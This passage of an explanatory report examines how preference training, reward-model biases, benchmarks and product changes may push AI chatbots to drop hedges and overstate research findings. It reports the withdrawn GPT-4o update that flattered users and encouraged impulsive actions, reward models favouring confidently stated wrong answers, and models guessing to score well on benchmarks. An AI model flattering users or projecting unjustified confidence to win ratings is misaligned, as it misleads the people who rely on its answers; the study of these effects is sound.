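Since e^gap equals the raters' odds, training multiplies the model's old odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, a model that started with even odds would end up with the same split as the raters. At β = 0.5 the exponent is 2, and at β = 0.1 it is 10. The table shows how often a model that started at 50% would write the plain version after training.

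| Raters who prefer the plain version | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

The result also depends on how often the model originally wrote the plain version. If it did so 10% of the time, a 60% preference would raise that to 20% at β = 0.5 and 86% at β = 0.1.

Other methods have similar effects. Direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, defines an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, which leads to the same rule. Some systems generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. If half of a model's answers contain hedges and the plain ones always score higher, the best of four will be plain 94% of the time, however small the difference in score.

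Real training only approximates this formula, which amplifies good preferences as well as bad ones. Suppose the hedged version is also more accurate, and 70% of raters would choose it for that reason alone. That gives it an advantage of 0.847, which outweighs the 0.405 for plainness if the two add. At β = 0.1, the model would then write the plain version only about 1% of the time. So raters' dislike of hedging does the most damage when they can't tell which answer is more accurate.

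In experiments on agreement with false beliefs, Shapira and colleagues found that the reward gap predicted which way a model's behavior would drift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same logic to shifts in the raters' state. Neither paper tested hedging, but the mathematics is not specific to one kind of bias.

### What raters choose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for hedges in four public preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". This fits the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which plain answers moved beliefs at least as much as emphatic ones.

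The dislike of hedges is small. The two percentages imply that a text with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time. If this reflected a 53% preference for plain wording, training at β = 0.1 would still raise the plain version's share from 50% to about 76%. The data can't show that hedges caused the rejections, because writers and models may hedge more when their answers are worse.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) deliberately varied the tone of answers by giving models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. One group rated the answers' quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious answers got the lowest quality ratings.

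The raters also missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers' own check found fewer. This suggests that raters take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, rather than just disliking hedges, so telling them to value accuracy more may not remove the bias. However, the instruction for caution was extreme. It asked for a "defensive" answer from someone unfamiliar with the topic, and it made refusals much more common. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals when comparing errors, but the remaining answers were still very different from a summary that keeps a "may".

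People sometimes prefer statements they know are false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), 74 people compared two versions of ChatGPT answers. One version bolded and underlined true statements and crossed out false ones in gray. The other had no markings. People chose the unmarked version in 223 of 370 comparisons, or 60% (61% in the paper's abstract).

This matches the preference in the worked example, but it may have reflected appearance more than truth, since participants described the unmarked version as neater. When other participants knew they would have to judge whether a sentence was true and wait 30 seconds after a mistake, the share choosing the unmarked version fell to 51%. People seem to want signs of unreliability more when they have to use the information.

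Another experiment in the series tested something closer to hedging. Participants saw two answers about a recent event that ChatGPT knew nothing about. One stated this, and the other gave false information. Although the instructions explained the difference, participants chose the false answer 70% of the time. In a repeat that also required participants to check a sentence, the figure was 68%.

Yet participants in the repeat experiment rated the importance of giving only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5, and that of giving information even if it is wrong at 1.25. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who say they prefer healthy food and then choose junk food. The contradiction is so large that some participants may also have misunderstood the task or answered carelessly. In the first experiment, simulated raters based on ChatGPT chose the admission of ignorance 71% of the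 time, compared with 30% for people. Replacing human raters with models could therefore change which answers training rewards.

Raters who see each pair of answers only once also can't judge how a model affects people who rely on it for longer. Zhou and colleagues had groups of 25 people answer 50 trivia questions with an AI's help, deciding each time whether to rely on it. Five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong for one group, and hedged but right for another. In the later rounds, when the AI's wording matched its accuracy for both groups, the group that had seen overconfident answers made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the other group. Overconfidence therefore harmed people's decisions for longer than excessive caution did.

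### How reward models score hedges

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on these kinds of data. They used it to score different ways of starting an answer to questions about the capitals of various countries. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86.

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements implies that people would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Real raters' preference was much weaker. The test probably exaggerates the bias, because the reward model scored openings such as "I think it's" without the name of the capital, so almost nothing but the wording differed. But the test still shows that a reward model can penalize hedges far more heavily than its training data justifies.

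They found a matching difference in GPT-3 and Llama 2 models, which are now very old. When asked to express their certainty, these models used more hedges than emphatic phrases before training on human feedback, and more emphatic phrases than hedges afterward.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and academic subjects. The five included the same OpenAssistant model and one that led a major reward model benchmark. Each answer began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

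A good reward model should score direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers. All five models instead tended to score wrong answers higher when they were stated directly. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The bias can therefore make a reward model favor a wrong answer over a correct one, and better data and newer base models have not removed it.

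Reward models also judge vagueness differently from people. Vagueness is easy to confuse with hedging. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines a vague answer as one with many broad claims and little detail, such as "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health". An answer can be vague without hedging, and a caveat such as "the trial enrolled only men under 60" is specific.

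Four reward models scored the vaguer of two answers higher about 61% of the time. People chose the vaguer answer much less often, and the models' rankings differed from the human majority's choice in more than half the cases. These human judgments came from three of the researchers, who rated 100 pairs of answers to technical questions about language processing, so ordinary users might not agree with them. When the answers differed in length, the models scored the longer one higher 60.1% of the time, while paid participants chose it 33.7% of the time.

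Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape criticism because they are harder to prove wrong. If so, a reward model that scores both vagueness and directness highly would favor broad statements without hedges. Many of the overgeneralized summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee collected fit that description, although no study has traced them to a reward model.

### Correcting the scores

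Fein and colleagues corrected the bias without retraining the reward models. They gave each model pairs of answers that differed only in the hedge and recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes before producing a score. Subtracting the average activations for plain answers from those for hedged ones gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations h for any new answer:

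corrected h = h − α(p · h)p,

where α sets how much to remove and α = 1 removes all of it.

The correction made the models better at choosing correct answers that contained hedges, without making them favor hedging in every case. A model still scored the direct wording higher when it could already pick the right answer from two plain ones, and scored the hedged wording higher when it couldn't. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

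The correction needs adjusting for each model. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer, and checked whether the label a reward model scored highest correlated with the model's ability to answer. Removing the whole direction for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.10, while removing half of the direction raised it to 0.33. Fein and colleagues did not train any language models with the corrected scores, so the effect on what users would read is unknown.

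Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, did take that step. They first showed that reward models gave higher scores to the same answer when it ended with a high confidence rating, whether the answer was good or bad. They then tried two remedies. One was to retrain the reward model so that high stated confidence raised the score of answers people had chosen and lowered the score of answers they had rejected. The other left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores during training:

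adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5).

Each answer is scored without its confidence rating, which runs from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores 1 point above the running average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 point below it loses 0.8. Higher confidence therefore increases the reward only when the answer scores above the running average.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on two sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

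| Training | CommonsenseQA: calibration error | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: calibration error | TruthfulQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.208 | 71.8% | 0.461 | 41.1% |
| Ordinary preference training | 0.173 | 76.4% | 0.425 | 46.5% |
| Ordinary scores, with confidence ratings in training | 0.222 | 77.5% | 0.548 | 44.1% |
| Retrained reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% | 0.399 | 47.0% |
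| Adjusted scores | 0.046 | 77.0% | 0.349 | 44.6% |

Both remedies reduced calibration error, and the resulting models did about as well in tests of general conversation as models trained in the ordinary way. A developer could therefore reduce this kind of overconfidence without making a chatbot noticeably worse at other things.

However, preference training seems to damage calibration mainly when it directly rewards expressions of confidence. Across six sets of questions and two ways of asking them, ordinary training reduced the Llama model's calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons, partly because the model became more accurate. When the training included confidence ratings and the uncorrected reward model scored them, error rose in 9 of 12.

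These remedies also have no independent measure of truth. They treat an answer as good if raters chose it or if the reward model scores it highly. If raters miss errors in assertive text, as Hosking and colleagues found, the corrected model could still learn to express confidence where it isn't justified.

Developers could also train reward models on examples of what to avoid. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to make them vaguer and trained the reward models to score them below the chosen ones. The models' disagreement with people about vagueness fell by about 23 percentage points. Developers could do the same with research findings, using a finding with its original "may" as the better answer and the version without it as the worse one. Belem and colleagues suggest training of this kind, with a penalty for rewrites that change the certainty of their source, but they have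 not tried it.

### Whether this explains overstated science

Most of this evidence concerns a model's doubt about its own answers, not uncertainty in scientific findings. Removing "I'm not sure" improves a correct answer about a capital city, but removing "may" from a summary of weak evidence overstates that evidence. Even a reward model corrected to score quiz answers perfectly might therefore favor a summary without the "may". If it recognized that a paper was about statins and heart attacks, it could score the more direct wording higher, as it should for a correct answer about a capital city.

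Raters may also feel differently about the two kinds of hedge. "I'm not sure" makes the assistant sound as if it doesn't know its subject, while "the study suggests" can sound like good scientific writing. When Peters and colleagues asked people which wording best fits a finding, 64% chose "this study suggests". If raters preferred it as often when comparing two summaries, training at β = 0.1 would cut the plain version's share from 50% to about 0.3%.

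That figure is no more realistic than the 98% in the opposite direction. People in that study chose among several wordings and knew the result, whereas someone rating a chatbot's answer often hasn't seen the source and can't tell whether the hedge belongs there. The experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues also show that people don't always pick what they endorse. The 60% preference in the worked example is an assumption, and no study has measured the real figure for research summaries.

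Belem and colleagues treat preference training as only one possible cause of certainty inflation, and note that earlier studies of hedging did not test rewriting. Models may also learn the conventions of different kinds of writing from their pretraining text. Science journalism often drops hedges, while radiology reports have standard ways of expressing degrees of doubt. This would explain why models changed certainty more often when imitating a newspaper than when paraphrasing, and less often in radiology. It explains less well why most models also raised certainty in plain paraphrases of research papers, which conventionally hedge.

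A universal dislike of hedging also doesn't easily explain the differences between models. In newspaper rewrites, GPT-5.4 tended to lower certainty and Gemini 3.5 Flash to raise it. Preference training could still be the cause, because companies collect different preference data and correct for different biases. But the cause would then have to lie in particular developers' choices, which outsiders can't inspect.

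If a 60% preference for plain wording acted alone at β = 0.1, models would remove almost every hedge. Yet they often rewrote even the least certain research findings without making them more certain, and in whole abstracts they inflated fewer than a quarter of all claims. Either the pressure against hedges is weaker than in that example, or rewards for accuracy and faithfulness offset much of it.

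A fairly cheap experiment could separate these explanations. Some developers release versions of the same open model from before and after preference training, and Leng and colleagues used two such pairs. Researchers could have both versions rewrite the same findings, then compare the rewrites using the judge that Belem and colleagues built. If preference training is the main cause, the later version should inflate certainty much more often. If both versions inflate it equally often, the tendency must come from earlier training, and correcting the reward model would remove it only by teaching the language model something new.

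## Product changes and audience behaviour

If people dislike hedging, the effects should appear not only in training data but also in how companies change their products and what people choose to share. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company promised to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" and said the update directly reflected user feedback. TechRadar's *‘We heard your feedback loud and clear’* (2026) quotes an OpenAI post saying the new model "reduces the cringe".

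GPT-5.3 Instant is good evidence that complaints can lead a developer to change a chatbot's wording, but OpenAI's examples of the changes are about safety warnings and tone. In one, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, first explains at length that it can't help anyone hit a real target. GPT-5.3 Instant drops this safety preamble and starts on the calculation. It keeps the scientific caveat that air drag matters a lot, and that real arrows reach 200 to 350 meters instead of the 845 given by the simple formula.

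Another example shows that safety caveats have little to do with doubt about facts. When asked about the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 offseason, GPT-5.2 Instant named one from the year before without hedging. OpenAI's example of "overly declarative phrasing" is "Stop. Take a breath." rather than an overconfident claim.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.3 Instant produces fewer hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. On questions in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and finance, its hallucination rate was 26.8% lower than that of earlier models when it used the web, and 19.7% lower when it didn't. The announcement doesn't give the rates themselves. A more accurate model's answers are less likely to be wrong, so it could drop some caveats without misleading anyone. But a test for false statements, like any fact-check, would probably not detect that a model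 had left out a word such as "may" when describing a finding.

The closest OpenAI came to testing evidential hedges was on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own scoring criteria. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3 Instant as having fewer caveats, but the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that hedging improved by 4.0 points in cases of "irreducible uncertainty", even though the overall score fell slightly, from 55.4% to 54.1%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) defines irreducible uncertainty as genuine medical ambiguity, as opposed to uncertainty that arises because the user has left something out.

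The improvement is small, and OpenAI gives no margin of error. HealthBench also tests conversations about health, not summaries of research. The result is still a reason not to treat the announcement as proof that ChatGPT stopped qualifying its claims when the evidence is uncertain.

Other updates don't show a steady move away from caution either. OpenAI described a February update to GPT-5.2 Instant as "more measured and grounded in tone". GPT-5.4 also tended to lower certainty in the newspaper rewrites that Belem and colleagues tested. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in May. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), its announcement of the new model, promises shorter answers and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes questions, but doesn't mention caveats. Shorter answers have less room for hedges, so they could unintentionally omit some.

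### The decline of medical disclaimers

The data on safety disclaimers cover a longer period. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to 17 models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", but not advice to see a doctor.

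| Year of release | Models tested | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Highest share for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | 16.5% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from only one model, and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 figure. But disclaimers also became rarer within product families. The disclaimer rate fell from 57.2% to 2.1% in one generation of Gemini's Flash models, and from 26.3% to zero in OpenAI's models.

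The results for medical images are less clear. Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but a simple average of their rates for the four 2025 models is about 10%. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26 to 69% of images, depending on the type.

The study can't show why disclaimers declined. Users may have found them annoying. Models that interpreted the images more accurately also tended to include fewer disclaimers, so developers may have decided that better models needed fewer warnings. The study used the models through developer interfaces, so its results don't cover warnings that a company's app might show elsewhere on the screen.

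The decline in disclaimers also does not show that AI systems stopped hedging about evidence, because an answer without a disclaimer can still describe the evidence as weak. Sharma and colleagues suggest that future studies examine hedging language too.

### User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. User ratings had contributed to this change. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

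OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update it discusses added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

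User reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI first gave it to a small number of people in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product using measures such as ratings and usage patterns. These people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

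Training a chatbot on user ratings could remove hedges if users gave more thumbs-up ratings to answers without them. Sycophancy differs from this certainty inflation because it depends on what the user already believes. An agreeable chatbot might tell a believer in a supplement that it works and a skeptic that the evidence is poor. That would reinforce what each already thought without making the chatbot's answers more certain on average.

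OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days, partly through user feedback. People can recognize flattery more easily than a missing "may", so users would complain less about lost hedges, and the problem could last much longer. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Certainty inflation could count as a reliability problem, but the company would have to measure it first.

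### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Some of the pressure on models to sound sure comes from benchmarks rather than users. Developers compare models on these standard sets of test questions, most of which give no credit for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students who guess in exams. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know", however small p is.

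A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only when

p > L / (1 + L).

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 point and 75% with a penalty of 3.

A later version of the work in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examines ten influential benchmarks. Only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little. Under its rules, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 out of 10, while an answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

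The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered a question twice, then declined to answer if it judged the two responses inconsistent. The table compares accuracy with an average score per question that subtracts a point for each error, so a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and safeguard |
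|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised its penalized score. A company trying to top an accuracy ranking would have a reason to leave the safeguard out, even though it made the models more trustworthy.

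Telling a model the scoring rule can also change how often it declines to answer. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. When the prompt made clear that errors carried no penalty, it declined 1.5%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

These benchmarks mostly test a model's doubt about its own answers, and they probably do less to discourage hedges about evidence. "Statins may reduce cardiovascular events" still answers the question, so a grader checking only the facts might score it the same as "Statins reduce cardiovascular events." Training for such tests could still teach a model to sound sure in general, but the *Nature* study didn't examine this. HealthBench, which is not among the ten, does reward appropriate hedging, so developers who care about their health scores have some reason to preserve it.

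### Sharing uncertain findings

People may also spread confident claims more widely than uncertain ones, whoever wrote them. Stavrova and colleagues studied 2.16 million Twitter posts from November 2017 to January 2023 that discussed research. A language model trained on human ratings scored each post's uncertainty on a seven-point scale. Among posts by the same user, those one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4% fewer retweets. Users whose posts were on average one standard deviation more uncertain got about 10% fewer retweets than others.

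The comparison within users is more reliable because it removes lasting differences between people, such as how interesting their field is. But strong findings may both attract more attention and get firmer wording, which would produce the same pattern. The 4% figure also depends on adjustments for features such as length and emotional language, and was 2% without those adjustments.

To test whether wording itself matters, Stavrova and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten posts in two versions, one that sounded certain and one that sounded uncertain. Each of 292 people read five certain posts and five uncertain ones. They were less willing to share the uncertain posts, by 0.22 of a standard deviation, and expected them to be less useful and less interesting to others.

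However, the two versions differed widely in wording. In one, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" protein absorption, while in the other, the study "suggests" that the probiotic "might potentially enhance" absorption. There was no plainly worded version, so the experiment can't distinguish a dislike of hedges from a liking for emphatic words.

The two kinds of text differed by an average of 1.87 points on the scale used for the Twitter posts, almost five times the standard deviation within users. If the relationship on Twitter were causal and held over a range this wide, the uncertain versions would get roughly 9 to 18% fewer retweets, though removing a single "may" would have a much smaller effect.

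This gives anyone who uses AI to write posts or headlines a small reason to choose firm wording. It also means that even if AI systems raised and lowered certainty equally often, the firmer versions might reach slightly more people. Chatbot companies have a less direct incentive, since a chatbot usually writes its answer for one person.

### Reasons to keep hedges

Companies also have reasons to preserve uncertainty, including the harm that confident mistakes cause. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a reporter who lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI had invented, and notes that checking AI text can use up the time it saves. In the same article, Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, says developers optimize for goals such as speed and user satisfaction, not truth.

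Most of these harms fall on users, and they affect developers only if people stop trusting or paying for the product. Invented quotations are also easier to expose than missing qualifiers.

The risk of lawsuits probably encourages companies to add disclaimers more than it encourages them to make their chatbots express uncertainty about evidence. A company can state that its chatbot is not a doctor without changing how the chatbot describes a trial. Despite this risk, even disclaimers had become uncommon in the answers that Sharma and colleagues tested, perhaps because companies rely on warnings in their terms of use.

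Professional customers may care more about hedges, since a doctor is more likely than a layperson to notice that an answer overstates a trial's findings. OpenAI now has products for clinicians. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the company works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers and look for responses that sound too confident. Their feedback also helps shape the free version of ChatGPT, so ordinary users could benefit.

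In one comparison, physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than answers written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and could use the internet but not AI. OpenAI doesn't report a separate result for overconfidence, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model expressed uncertainty better than the physicians did.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, also favors admitting uncertainty over giving confident information that may be wrong. OpenAI cites this policy in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the research by Kalai and colleagues. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, however, "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, a default that is easier to override than a rule such as "Do not lie".

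It is hard to tell whether models follow the guideline on expressing uncertainty. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-5.3 Instant complied 84% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-4o 72%. Guo and Wolfe don't report a separate figure for this guideline. The prompts covered 225 topics, with fewer than three prompts per topic on average, which is too few to measure a change in hedging.

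None of these OpenAI documents gives data on how hedging affects ratings, subscriptions or continued use of ChatGPT. The announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant doesn't give the number of users who complained about caveats. TechRadar suggests that subtle choices of style can keep people coming back, but this is a journalist's opinion.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants were put off by "I'm not sure" but not by "It's not clear". If real customers react the same way, a chatbot could describe weak evidence as weak without driving them away.
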